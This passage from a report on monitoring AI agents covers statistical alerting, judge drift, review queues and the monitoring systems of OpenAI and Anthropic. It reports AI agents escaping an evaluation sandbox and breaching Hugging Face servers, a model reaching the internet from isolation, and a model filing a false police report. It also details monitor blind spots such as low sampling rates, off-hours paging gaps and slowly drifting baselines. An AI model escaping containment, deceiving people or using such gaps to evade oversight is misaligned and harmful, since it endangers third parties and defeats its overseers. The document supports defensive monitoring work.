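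Ruling out a smaller amount of harm takes many more reviews. If only 40 of the 600 flagged sessions are harmful, there is a 25% chance that 20 reviews find none of them. Finding no harm in 20 reviews shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than 14% of the flagged sessions are harmful, which could still be more than 80 sessions a day.

Alarms in industrial plants can stay on for similar reasons. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) lists three for alarms that last more than 24 hours: the corrective action doesn't work, equipment is broken or out of service, or the right alarm limit depends on what the plant is doing. The third resembles a changed baseline.

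### Has the system changed, or the monitor?

*Who Drifted* describes a way to automate the second check in the table. A cheap language model scores every answer a product gives, and a stronger model, the judge, scores about 30% of them. If the judge's scores fall, either the product has become worse or the judge has become stricter. To find out which, the system keeps up to 200 anchors, which are old answers that people have already rated. After every fifth new answer, it picks an anchor at random and has the current judge score it again. A change in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the average gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings moves, the judge must have changed.

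An e-process tests for a move in each direction on each scoring criterion. With five criteria, that makes ten tests, and each must reach 100 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 10%. The system then combines this alarm with the one from the main test of the product:

- If the anchors raise an alarm alone, before the main test, or within a set number of answers after it, the system concludes that the judge changed.
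- If the main test raises an alarm and the anchors stay quiet throughout that period, called the guard window, it concludes that the product changed.

The experiments used one dataset of assistant answers and one of summaries. Each run had 1,200 items, with a change at item 300. In one experiment, a newer Gemini model replaced the judge and raised average scores by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how often the system detected the change.

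| Anchors | How often the judge scores one | Detected, assistant answers | Detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Every 20 items | 4 of 60 runs | 4 of 60 runs |
| 150 | Every 8 items | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | Every 5 items | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

After the change, the judge scored only about 45 anchors with the smallest set and about 180 with the largest. Even with the largest set, detection typically took about 500 items. The system never attributed this change to the product, but that error was unlikely because the main test detects only falling scores and the new judge was more lenient.

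Giving the judge stricter instructions was a harder test, because the resulting drop in scores could look like evidence that the product had become worse. With a guard window of 50 items, the system attributed the drop to the product in 29 of 120 runs on assistant answers and 5 of 120 on summaries. With a window of 300 items, these counts fell to 10 and 0. But in half of the runs the product had also become worse, and the study still counted "the judge changed" as the only correct conclusion. Seven of the ten remaining errors came from those runs, where attributing the drop to the product was partly right. Teams using this rule should test the product again after dealing with the judge, since a real fault may have appeared at the same time.

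The version with 200 anchors costs about 0.64 times as much as having the judge score every item, and the anchors account for about 0.20 of that. A cheaper version costs 0.21 times as much as full scoring but misses most declines in the product. The 200-anchor version still missed 17 of 60 declines in assistant answers when the judge hadn't changed, and 2 of 60 in summaries.

Rating 200 anchors would take the team in the running example ten days of reviews. The team could avoid most of this work by storing each monitor's original scores and comparing new scores with them. This can reveal that a monitor has changed without human ratings, though ratings help show whether the new version is better or worse. The stored set should include confirmed harmful sessions, because 200 sessions chosen at random would probably contain none. It should also cover the main kinds of work, since a change that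 affects only one kind could otherwise go unnoticed.

A new version of the agent can change an activation probe's scores even if the probe itself hasn't changed. The team should therefore run the stored sessions through the new model before concluding that users or the agent are behaving differently.

### Silencing repeats and restarting the detector

The simplest response to a persistent signal is to open one incident at the first alert and silence the repeats. This can't increase the number of false alerts, so a limit on their expected number (PFER) still holds. However, if a new kind of harm begins in the same stream while the detector is already far above its threshold, the team sees no new alert.

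Silencing repeats can also raise the false share of alerts. Suppose one real problem produces 24 alerts in a day and other streams produce three false ones. The false share is 3 in 27, or 11%, if every repeat counts, but 3 in 4, or 75%, if the real problem counts once. The second figure is more useful because the team has four cases to handle, three of them false. A false discovery rate (FDR) that counts repeats as separate discoveries makes the alerts look much more reliable than they are.

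The team could instead restart the detector from zero after each alert. Dandapanthula and Ramdas's guarantee doesn't cover restarts, but for CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, a short argument still limits the average number of false alerts. While a stream is normal, each hour adds at most 1 to the expected evidence. Restarting after a false alert removes at least 14,400, the alert threshold in the 20-stream example, because it resets the evidence to zero. In 720 hours, a normal stream therefore produces at most 720/14,400 = 0.05 false alerts on average, including any after a restart. This assumes that each new bet is still fair given everything that has happened so far.

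Restarting the detector clears its old evidence, which removes the 26 hours of leftover alerts. It helps much less while the rise continues. At a flag rate of 2%, a restarted detector reaches its threshold again after three or four hours, producing six to eight alerts a day from one stream. Five such streams would produce at least 30 a day. Restarting is more useful for checking whether a problem has ended than for limiting the workload. The team should also test any automatic restart before relying on it, because Han and Qu's forecasting filter became less accurate when repeated alarms kept partly resetting it.

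### When old discoveries pay for new mistakes

Repeated alerts cause another problem for methods such as alpha-investing, in which each discovery earns more error allowance for later tests. Suppose a real problem produces 168 alerts in a week, one every hour, and the FDR limit is 10%. The team could then raise 18 false alerts in a row and stay within the limit, because only 18 of the 186 alerts, or 9.7%, would be false. Reviewers would spend almost a full day on those 18 alerts without finding anything.

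Ramdas and colleagues call this piggybacking, because later tests ride on the success of earlier ones. It can happen even without duplicate alerts, whenever a period with many real problems is followed by a quiet one. They propose a measure called the decaying-memory FDR, which gives old alerts less weight. It uses two running totals:

V(t) = δ × V(t − 1) + 1 if test t raises a false alert

R(t) = δ × R(t − 1) + 1 if test t raises any alert

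The decaying-memory FDR is the expected value of V(t)/max(R(t), 1). If δ is 1, alerts keep their full weight and this is the ordinary FDR. If δ is 0.99, an alert's weight falls to 0.37 after 100 further tests and 0.05 after 300. In the example, the 168 true alerts would have a combined weight of about 82 at the end of the week, which would fall to about 4 after 300 tests without an alert. A single false alert would then make up about 20% of the total weight, compared with 0.6% if all the alerts still counted fully.

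To control this measure, the method also multiplies the remaining error allowance by δ at each test, so allowance gained from old discoveries fades as their weight in the measure does. Before the first discovery, the starting allowance doesn't fade and shrinks only by the amount each test uses.

Ramdas and colleagues simulated 1,000 tests in which most hypotheses were real discoveries, followed by 1,000 in which few were. An ordinary version of LORD produced a large spike in false discoveries after the switch. A version with δ at 0.99 produced a much smaller spike but found somewhat fewer of the real discoveries in the second half.

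A method with fading memory can still use up its allowance, which is called alpha-death. Ramdas and colleagues suggest that the method then stop testing until the weighted number of alerts is close to zero, and restart with a fresh allowance. In a simulation where 1% of hypotheses were real, this let the method make discoveries again, while a version that never paused stayed at zero. But with δ at 0.99, the weight of even a single alert takes 229 steps to fall to 0.1, the level they used for restarting, and a safety team may not want to stop testing for that long. Ramdas and colleagues also suggest resetting the method on fixed dates instead, such as the start of each quarter.

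The guarantee for decaying-memory FDR also requires independent tests. Hourly alerts from one detector are far from independent because they mostly reuse the same evidence. The team should therefore combine repeated alerts into one incident before applying any of these methods, and use decaying-memory FDR only on the resulting incidents.

### Accepting a new baseline

If reviewers conclude that the rise from 1% to 3% is harmless, the team can test for a rise above 3% instead. If the team bets that the rate has doubled again to 6%, each flagged session still multiplies the evidence by 2, but each unflagged one now multiplies it by 0.94/0.97. The detector raises no alarm at 3% and would detect a rise to 6% in about an hour.

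But the new test is less sensitive to the same number of extra harmful sessions. The table shows how long the evidence takes to reach 14,400 if a fault starts adding 200 flagged sessions a day, or one percentage point.

| Baseline | Rate after the fault | Rate the detector bets on | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 3 hours |
| 3% | 4% | 4% | 7 hours |
| 3% | 4% | 6% | Usually never |

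The team should therefore split its bet between small and large rises. It also needs to set the baseline carefully. At a rate of 3%, the number of flags in one day typically varies by about 24 by chance, which changes the measured rate by 0.12 percentage points. If the team assumes 3% when the true rate is 3.12%, each hour's evidence has an expected value of about 2.8 instead of 1, which breaks the false-alarm guarantee. A baseline of 3.25% would leave some room for error. The new test should use only sessions that arrive after the team has fixed the baseline.

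A new baseline can make continuing harm look normal. In the earlier example, 40 of the 600 flagged sessions were harmful, and 20 reviews had a 25% chance of missing them all. If the team then accepts 3% as normal, those 40 sessions a day become part of the baseline. The new detector would correctly raise no alarm, because the rate hasn't risen further. Yet this one product would have 1,200 harmful sessions in 30 days, four times as many as the whole service normally has.

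Updating the baseline automatically can hide a gradual rise in harm. Suppose the system sets each week's baseline to the previous week's flag rate and bets on a doubling. If harm makes the flag rate grow by 10% a week, each week's rise is too small for evidence to build up. After half a year, the flag rate would rise from 1% to 12%, probably without an alert. A person should therefore approve each new baseline after comparing it with both the previous baseline and the original.

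Giving the new activity its own stream is often better. Suppose all the extra flags come from one customer with 1,000 sessions a day, 410 of which the monitor flags. The other 19,000 sessions still have a flag rate of 1%, so the team can keep the original baseline for them and set a separate one of about 41% for the customer. Adding a 21st stream raises the alert threshold only from 14,400 to 15,120. This works only if reviewers can identify where the extra flags come from.

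### Switching alerts on and off

A detector whose evidence hovers around the threshold of 14,400 may start many separate alerts in a day. The team can prevent this by ending alerts at a lower threshold than the one that starts them. For example, an alert could start at 14,400 and end only when the evidence falls to 1, which takes about four hours at the normal flag rate. The false-alarm guarantee still depends only on the upper threshold, because the lower one can only reduce the number of separate alerts.

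After a long rise in the flag rate, the evidence may be so high that the alert takes more than a day to end. A separate test can show much sooner that the rate has returned to normal. Its null hypothesis is that the rate is still at least 2%, and its alternative is that the rate is 1%. Each flagged session halves this test's evidence, and each unflagged one multiplies it by 0.99/0.98. At a rate of 1%, the evidence reaches 100 in about two hours. If the rate is still 2% or higher, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

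A team can also wait before starting an alert. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, tested a rule that requires three threshold crossings in a row. They wanted to know when a stream of jailbreak prompts began to come from an attack method that the defenders hadn't seen before. Their detector works as follows:

1. For each known attack method, calculate how unusual the new prompt's internal representation in the model would be for that method.
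2. Average this measure over the last ten prompts.
3. Take the average for the known method that fits best.
4. Raise an alarm if this number is above the threshold after three prompts in a row.

The null hypothesis is that one of the known methods explains the stream, so a switch from one known method to another shouldn't raise an alarm. A monitoring team could similarly accept several baselines, such as one for weekdays and another for weekends, and alert only when none of them fits.

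The researchers compared this rule, which waits for three crossings, with one that raises an alarm at the first. They set both thresholds to meet the same false-alarm limits on known methods. Waiting for three crossings raised the share of new attack methods detected from 38% to 47%, but it also increased the average delay among detected cases from 7.5 to 8.9 prompts.

The stricter rule, which requires three crossings in a row, detects more because it allows a lower threshold within the same false-alarm limit. Known attack methods mostly cause brief crossings, which this rule ignores. At the same threshold, it could never detect more than a rule that alerts on the first crossing, because three crossings in a row always include a first one. In a separate comparison, requiring four crossings raised detection to 52% and the delay to 10.0 prompts.

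The three averages cover only 12 different prompts, so three crossings aren't three independent pieces of evidence. In the main test, with 1,000 prompts per stream, the three-crossing rule detected 46% of new methods, while a version of Shiryaev–Roberts that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 65%. An advantage of the three-crossing rule is that the old attack method stops affecting it after 12 prompts. But it still raised a false alarm in 61% of streams when the attack switched between known methods every five prompts.

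Waiting for three crossings would probably delay alerts from the team's hourly detectors by two hours for little benefit, since these detectors already accumulate evidence over time. The rule is better suited to monitors that judge each session or short period separately. Qian and colleagues tested it only on attack prompts, so the results don't show how it would work on ordinary traffic.

Their system keeps escalating every prompt in the stream after an alarm. In a replay of stored attacks, this raised the share of successful attacks blocked by one existing safeguard from 39.7% to 47.1%, assuming that escalation always prevents the harm. It also escalated an extra 8% of prompts in the streams where a new method appeared. For a product with 20,000 sessions a day, 8% would be 1,600 escalations, so a team that can do only 20 reviews a day would have to send them to a stricter automatic check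 instead.

### Standing alarms in industrial plants

Chemical plants and refineries have long had to deal with alarms that stay on. The International Society of Automation (ISA) published its alarm standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009. The International Electrotechnical Commission followed in 2014 with IEC 62682, which ISA used as the starting point for its 2016 revision. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, publishes a third widely used guide, EEMUA 191, whose latest edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024).

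The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises definitions and targets from earlier editions. A standing alarm is one whose cause is still present. It becomes a stale alarm after being active for a long time, such as 24 hours. An operator can shelve a troublesome alarm, which removes it from the display until a control such as a time limit brings it back.

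| Number of stale alarms | Rating |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Meets the ISA and IEC target |
| Fewer than 10 | Meets the EEMUA target |
| More than 20 | Poor |

The guidance treats many stale alarms as a sign of poor maintenance, poorly chosen alarms or a plant running outside its safe limits. It recommends starting with the alarms that cause the most trouble, and reviewing the full list only if that isn't enough. It gives no experimental evidence for the targets, and the agreement between ISA and IEC isn't independent support because each standard drew on the other. It also says other industries should adjust the numbers. The same targets allow an operator about one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day, so an AI monitoring team with 20 reviews can handle far fewer repeated alerts.

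*Principles for alarm systems design* distinguishes three ways of hiding an alarm. Filtering removes it from every part of the system. Suppression removes it from the main display but keeps it available elsewhere. Shelving removes it manually and temporarily, and is intended as a last resort for irrelevant alarms that the other two methods missed. An AI monitoring team should avoid filtering a persistent signal, because the team needs a record of the evidence to tell whether the problem is growing or has ended.

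Some of the statistical remedies also have industrial counterparts. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) covers deadbands (gaps between the levels that start and end an alarm) and delays before an alarm starts or ends. Waiting for three crossings is one such delay.

Silencing an active signal for a fixed period reduces the workload without letting the team forget the signal. An hourly alert fires 168 times a week, but with a seven-day silence the team sees it once. If a second problem starts at a random time during the silence, the silence delays the alert for it by three and a half days on average. The team can shorten this delay by running another detector, with a higher baseline, during the silence.

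### A procedure for confirmed signals

The definition of an alarm in the industrial guidance includes a problem that requires the operator to act. Once someone else is responsible for fixing a confirmed problem, reading more of the same alerts no longer helps much, and the signal can leave the daily queue. The team could handle this as follows:

1. Open one incident at the first alert, and attach all repeats to it. Count the incident once in any FDR calculation.
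2. On the same day, review five flagged sessions chosen at random and have the monitor score the stored sessions again. Review 15 more before accepting a harmless explanation.
3. Record the cause and name one owner with a deadline. For continuing harm, this should be an engineer who can fix or withdraw the faulty version. For a faulty monitor, it should be the person who maintains it.
4. Silence the repeats for a fixed time, such as one day for continuing harm and seven days for a harmless change. Keep recording the evidence. Require the owner to give a new reason for each extension.
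5. Move harmless new activity to its own stream if possible. Otherwise, start a second detector just above the current flag rate, using only new sessions.
6. Review another five random flagged sessions every week while the incident is open.
7. Return the incident to the daily queue at once if the second detector alerts, a recheck finds harm in a signal that the team had judged harmless, reviewers see a more serious kind of harm, or the owner misses the deadline.
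8. Close the incident when the test for a return to normal reaches 100, and restart the original detector from zero. If the team has permanently accepted a new baseline, close the incident once the new detector is running and keep the weekly rechecks for a fixed period.

The weekly rechecks need reviews set aside for them. If the team reserves three of its 20 daily reviews, it has 21 a week for rechecks, enough for four open incidents, and 17 a day for new alerts. A fifth incident would exceed the reserve, so the team should first resolve one of the others. This limit of four open incidents is close to the ISA and IEC target for stale alarms.

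Five reviews a week won't find rare harm quickly. If harm grows to 20% of the flagged sessions, one weekly recheck has a 67% chance of finding a case, and two have an 89% chance. At 5%, one recheck has only a 23% chance. The team should do more rechecks for signals that could involve severe harm, even if the first 20 reviews found nothing.

While a faulty monitor's alerts are silent, the team may have no other check for the same kind of harm. The owner should restore the monitor's previous version if one is available. If not, the team can use the monitor's share of the daily reviews for random sessions of the kind it was meant to check, although such a small sample would reveal only common problems.

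## Human reviewers, queues and the systems now in use

Silencing repeated alerts lowers a team's average workload, but new alerts still arrive unevenly. Reviewers who can finish 20 cases a day may get 12 alerts on Monday and 31 on Tuesday, and a case may take anywhere from ten minutes to half a day. An alert's waiting time depends on this variation as well as on the average workload.

### Review as a queue

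Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple model for this. Alerts arrive at random at an average rate of λ a day, and one reviewer takes them in order of arrival. Review times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution, and the reviewer can finish μ cases a day on average when there is always work to do. If λ is below μ, the average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review is

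1/(μ − λ) days.

The formula follows in three steps:

1. Over a long period, the queue grows from n cases to n + 1 as often as it shrinks from n + 1 to n. If pₙ is the share of time with n cases in the queue, then λpₙ = μpₙ₊₁.
2. Each extra case therefore makes a queue length less likely by the factor ρ = λ/μ, and the average number of cases works out as ρ/(1 − ρ).
3. A new alert finds that many cases ahead of it on average. Those cases and the alert itself take 1/μ days each, which adds up to 1/(μ − λ).

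With a capacity of 20 reviews a day, the model gives these results.

| Alerts a day | Average time to completion | Average cases in the queue | Chance of taking more than a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 hours | 1 | Under 0.01% |
| 15 | 4.8 hours | 3 | 0.7% |
| 18 | Half a day | 9 | 14% |
| 19 | 1 day | 19 | 37% |
| 19.5 | 2 days | 39 | 61% |
| 20 | No limit | No limit | – |

Going from 18 alerts a day to 19.5 adds 8% to the workload but quadruples the average time to clear an alert. At 20 a day, the backlog keeps growing over the long run, because reviewers can't use idle time on a quiet morning to clear alerts that arrive on a busy afternoon.

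The earlier allocations, which use all 20 daily reviews, avoid this problem only if the team picks each day's 20 highest-ranked sessions and drops the rest. With a fixed threshold, the number of alerts varies from day to day. If the threshold produces an average of 20 independent alerts a day, more than 20 arrive on about 44% of days. The team must then either drop cases it would have read on a quieter day or let them wait.

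Reviewers may also be unable to take one another's cases. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank's agent that may have broken a compliance rule while signing up a client. Whoever reviews the flag needs to know the field well enough to tell a defensible judgment from a discriminatory one. Suppose a team has four reviewers who can each do five cases a day, and 18 alerts arrive daily. If anyone can take any case, the average alert is resolved in about 0.6 days, including the wait. If each reviewer takes only one kind of case, and 4.5 alerts of each kind arrive daily, the average rises to two days, because one specialist may be idle while another has a backlog.

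### Bursts and spare capacity

The model assumes that alerts arrive independently, but false alarms often come in groups. If alerts arrive in groups of b, the average time to completion is (b + 1)/2 times as long. The automated job in the earlier example started seven similar sessions in a row, and the monitor flagged them all. If all 18 of the day's alerts came in groups of seven, the average alert would take two days instead of half a day.

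A larger burst can disrupt a team's work for weeks. Suppose a new version of an agent adds 80 alerts in one day and the rate then returns to normal. An alert that arrives just after the burst waits four days while the reviewers clear the 80 cases ahead of it. How long the backlog lasts depends on how much capacity the team normally has to spare:

| Normal alerts a day | Spare reviews a day | Days to clear 80 extra alerts |
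|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2 | 40 |
| 15 | 5 | 16 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 |

If a normal day brings 15 alerts, that month's average is still under 18 a day. A manager who looked only at the average would conclude that the team had stayed within its budget, although alerts had waited behind the backlog for half the month.

A team that keeps some review capacity spare catches less harm on ordinary days. In the earlier allocation example, the four best blocks of five reviews found 8.3 harmful sessions a day, and the three best would find 6.8. The team can recover some of the lost value by using the five spare reviews for work that can wait, such as random checks and weekly rechecks of old incidents, and stopping that work when a burst arrives.

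### Priority classes and paging

Reviewing urgent alerts first gets them finished much sooner and delays the others only slightly, provided that few alerts are urgent. Suppose 19.5 alerts arrive a day and two of them are urgent. If the reviewer finishes the current alert and then takes any urgent one, urgent alerts take about 2.5 hours on average instead of two days, while the others take 2.2 days. If 15 of the 19.5 are urgent, those 15 take about six hours each and the rest take nearly eight days. The average over all alerts stays at two days because priority classes only change the order of the work.

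An agent can do serious damage in much less than 2.5 hours. For the most dangerous alerts, a team can avoid the wait by paging someone on call. That person has to stop other work or get out of bed to look, so a false page is more disruptive than a false alert in the daily queue, and pages need their own, stricter limit.

In the running example, one false page every 30 days is one per three million harmless sessions, which is 150 times stricter than the 0.005% limit for a single monitor. Setting a threshold this strict by conformal calibration would take at least a month of harmless traffic. Teams can instead let an automated investigator gather more evidence before it pages anyone.

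If the team pages people only during office hours, the time of an alert can matter more than the length of the queue. An alert raised at 6 p.m. on Friday waits 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, even if the queue is empty.

### How false alarms affect reviewers

The queue model treats the thousandth review as no worse than the first. In practice, people who see mostly false alerts may begin to read them carelessly. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, define alert fatigue using three quantities:

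- the share of alerts that nobody judges
- the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly call malicious
- the fall in analysts' accuracy since the start of their shift.

Fatigue sets in when at least one of these exceeds what the organisation can tolerate. According to the survey, analysts cope with long runs of useless alerts by suppressing whole categories, skimming by severity, or relying too much on the severity score that the tool assigns. Skimming by severity is a poor substitute for reading, since severity alone was much worse at ranking real attacks than a combined score in the tests by Uetz and colleagues.

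Evidence for the size of these effects is weaker. The survey's evidence for the fall in accuracy is analysts' impressions and practitioners' reports, which can show that people notice a decline but not how large it is. Few of its 87 core studies tested a method in a working security centre. The survey also cites a measurement from one large centre, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack, the same as the share of harmful sessions in the running example.

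Even a moderate fall in accuracy can cancel the benefit of extra reviews. If reviewers recognise 90% of the harmful sessions they read, they find 7.5 of the 8.3 in the earlier example's 20 reviews. Adding the next two best blocks brings the load to 30 reviews, which contain 9.6 harmful sessions. If the extra work lowers the reviewers' accuracy to 75%, they find only 7.2. They find more with the longer list only if their accuracy stays above about 78%.

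### OpenAI's monitoring

In March 2026, OpenAI disclosed results from five months of monitoring its own coding agents. IT Brief UK reports that the system had covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of what an agent did on a task). About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them because of internal red-teaming. No real conversation reached the highest level, which is meant for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

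That is about seven moderate alerts a day, which a small team could review. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the monitor raised such alerts on at most one trajectory in 20,000, or 0.005%. This equals the false-alarm limit for each monitor in the running example, but the two aren't directly comparable because OpenAI's figure includes true alerts and staged attacks.

OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. How much this shows depends on the number of reports. If there were ten, the monitor could still miss up to 26% of such cases at 95% confidence. Employees also report only what they notice, so the comparison may leave out cases that are harder to notice.

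On 29 October, OpenAI described a larger system, which Diario TI (2026) and NDTV Profit both reported in detail. It has four layers, and each one spends more computation on fewer cases:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | Flag possible problems, with settings that accept many false alarms in order to miss little |
| 1: model-based reviewer | Reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use |
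| 2: investigating agent | Reconstructs the case, reads more of the agent's history and can run code in isolation |
| 3: automated investigation | For sensitive work, compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person |

A calculation with invented rates shows why a developer would build such a chain. Suppose the probes flag 5% of the 99,990 harmless sessions in the running example, the model-based reviewer passes on 2% of those, and the investigator passes on 10% of the remainder. About ten false alerts a day would reach people. If the three layers pass on 99%, 95% and 95% of harmful sessions, 8.9 of the 10 harmful sessions would reach them too. The team would receive about 19 cases a day, just within its capacity, though the average case would take a day to complete.

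OpenAI also sends the model-based reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag, because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. In the example, this adds about 4,750 sessions and nearly doubles the reviewer's work. If the later layers made errors at the same rates on these sessions, they would send people nine or ten more false alerts a day, and the total would exceed the team's capacity. The real number should be lower, because the probes didn't flag these sessions, but a random sample can still use up human reviews. OpenAI's frontier training runs and internal traffic from its coding agent, Codex, go straight to the model-based reviewer.

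When paging is on at OpenAI, the most urgent alerts usually reach security and training staff within 15 minutes. Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent the company from leaving it on at all times for every workload. Only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. Alerts from other workloads can do so only in office hours, and paging is off for internal Codex traffic. Some critical alerts can already pause the work automatically, and OpenAI is developing a safeguard that would do so if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would limit how long a dangerous agent could run unattended, but each false alert that nobody dismissed in time would stop legitimate work.

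The external version, which covers customers' use of the most capable models, can pause a conversation and send an alert to a business customer, but it doesn't routinely pass cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. The customer's security team therefore needs an escalation budget too.

### A replay and a live detection

OpenAI supported its October account with two cases. The first was a replay of an incident from July 2026, when its agents left an isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and later broke into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company's misalignment monitors weren't running in that evaluation. When OpenAI ran the recorded behaviour past its current monitors, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first got out, which was more than 30 hours before the actual breach of Hugging Face.

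The replay shows that the monitors can recognise this incident in time. It is weak evidence that they would catch the next one, because OpenAI expanded the system after studying the July case, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has appeared. The replay also doesn't test whether a person would have responded. In an evaluation of this kind, people would presumably receive pages only in office hours, so an alert on a Friday evening could have waited 63 hours, about twice the warning time.

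The second case happened live, during a training run in September, when a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its frontier models while it improved containment.

This is better evidence, since the monitors and the people both had to work without the answer in advance. But it is one success, with no count of similar events that the monitors missed. It also happened in frontier training, the only kind of work whose alerts can page someone at any hour, so the 18-minute response time doesn't apply to other workloads.

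METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tested an earlier version of OpenAI's internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. They estimated that it was set up to monitor only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, states that the company now monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

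### Anthropic's monitoring and METR's review

In the system described in Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, automated monitors read transcripts of internal use after the event, and these monitors are weaker models than the ones they check (Diario TI, 2026). The share they read depends on the type of traffic. They read all extended-thinking outputs from common agent software, 5% of a broader group of such outputs that involve tools, and 25% of impactful tool calls by common coding agents (rud.is, 2026). For some other traffic the rate is 0.2%, and Diario TI reports that this group included incidents from Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations.

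Sampling can reveal a frequent problem but easily misses a single serious event. The table gives the chance that the sample includes at least one harmful item, if each item is selected independently.

| Sampling rate | One harmful item | Ten harmful items | Items needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 1,497 |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 25% | 25% | 94% | 11 |

These are upper limits on detection, because the monitor must also recognise the harm once it reads the item. A low rate may be reasonable for work that can't cause much damage. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend setting monitoring intensity according to the risk of each deployment, and criticise the practice of basing it on engineering budgets.

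METR reviewed Anthropic's report in October and found that human review came days after the event. It also concluded that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards. Delays of several days can occur when a queue is close to capacity, and more reviewers would then help. They can also occur when someone reads the flags only at fixed times, which a new schedule would solve without adding staff.

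Detection can take much longer than review. One of Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. The difference from OpenAI's 15 minutes partly reflects different purposes. A transcript review that takes days can still show a developer what its models do and support a decision to withdraw one, but it can't stop an action already under way.

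### What a lack of alerts can show

An empty queue may mean that nothing harmful happened, or that the monitors missed it. OpenAI went five months without an alert at the highest severity, which is stronger evidence that such conversations were rare if the monitor's recall is high. If the monitor recognised each such conversation independently with 80% probability, it would have only a 4% chance of missing both of two. With 10% probability, it would have a 5% chance of missing all of 28.

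OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take long observation to detect. Small changes in what a monitor reads can also greatly change its output. According to Diario TI, METR found that in one incident with Anthropic's Mythos 5, a monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. A team that saw only the 1% figure would have judged the model's behaviour far too favourably.

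The path from the monitor to the reviewer can also fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that flags from the affected chats never reached any review process, so the lack of alerts gave reviewers no information about what the chats contained. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human turn from the period, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and a high-risk mark doesn't prove bad intent.

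### Planted cases and random audits

A team can measure misses by planting harmful test sessions in the stream and counting how many the reviewers recognise. Suppose it plants 100. The monitors raise alerts on 85, of which 75 rank high enough for review, and the reviewers recognise 68. Recall for the whole process is 68%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 58% to 77%. The count at each stage also shows where the misses occur, with 15 at the monitors, ten at the ranking and seven at review.

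Planting one case a day would take 100 days and use about 4% of the team's reviews. If the team only wants to test the monitors, it can run thousands of stored cases through them and remove the resulting alerts before they reach the queue. To test the reviewers, it has to leave the planted cases in the queue and hide which ones they are. Someone should keep a list of the planted cases so that a test doesn't lead to a real shutdown, and the team should exclude them from its precision figures and calibration data.

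The same method can measure fatigue directly. If the team plants 50 cases early in reviewers' shifts and 50 late, a fall in recognition from 90% to 70% would be unlikely to be due to chance. However, the test may understate fatigue, because reviewers may pay closer attention when they find harmful cases more often. When only 1% of real alerts are true, adding one planted case to every 20 reviews raises the share of harmful cases to about 6%.

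Planted cases test only the kinds of harm that someone thought of. OpenAI uses recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. It also has auditor agents that change a task or environment, watch how a model responds and try again. When an auditor provokes a failure, OpenAI can check whether its safeguards detect and contain it. These searches can find failures that no engineer had written down, but models are getting better at recognising artificial environments and may behave differently in them.

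Random audits can find failures that nobody imagined, because every session has a known chance of selection. If reviewers read a random 5% of the sessions that the probes didn't flag, each harmful session they find represents about 20. If they find six in a month, they can estimate that the probes missed 120, with a plausible range of about 44 to 261 due to chance. If the probes flagged 180 harmful sessions in that month, their estimated recall is 180/300, or 60%.

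A sample this large needs a model to do most of the reading, and the model also misses some harmful sessions. If it recognises only half of them in both groups, the true numbers are 240 unflagged and 360 flagged. Recall is still 60%, but there are twice as many harmful sessions as the model found. If the model does worse on the unflagged sessions, which may be subtler, the real recall is below 60%. Testing the model on planted cases of varying difficulty can show how large this error might be.

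Users' reactions offer a third check. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method in which reasoning models search people's responses to an AI system for signs that it failed. A user's complaint about a deleted file can expose an error that every monitor missed. The method is less likely to help when the user wants the harmful result or never notices it.

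### Figures that would let outsiders judge a budget

A count of alerts says little about whether a developer's escalation budget is adequate. Suppose two companies each report 1,000 alerts in five months. At the first, half of the alerts are true and the monitors catch 80% of harmful sessions, so they found 500 and missed 125. At the second, 5% of the alerts are true and recall is 10%, so the monitors found 50 and missed 450. To tell such companies apart, outsiders would need these figures:

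| Figure to publish | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Alerts per reviewer, on average and on the busiest days | How close the queue is to its capacity |
| Time from event to alert and from alert to completed review, including the slowest 5% | Whether people could still intervene |
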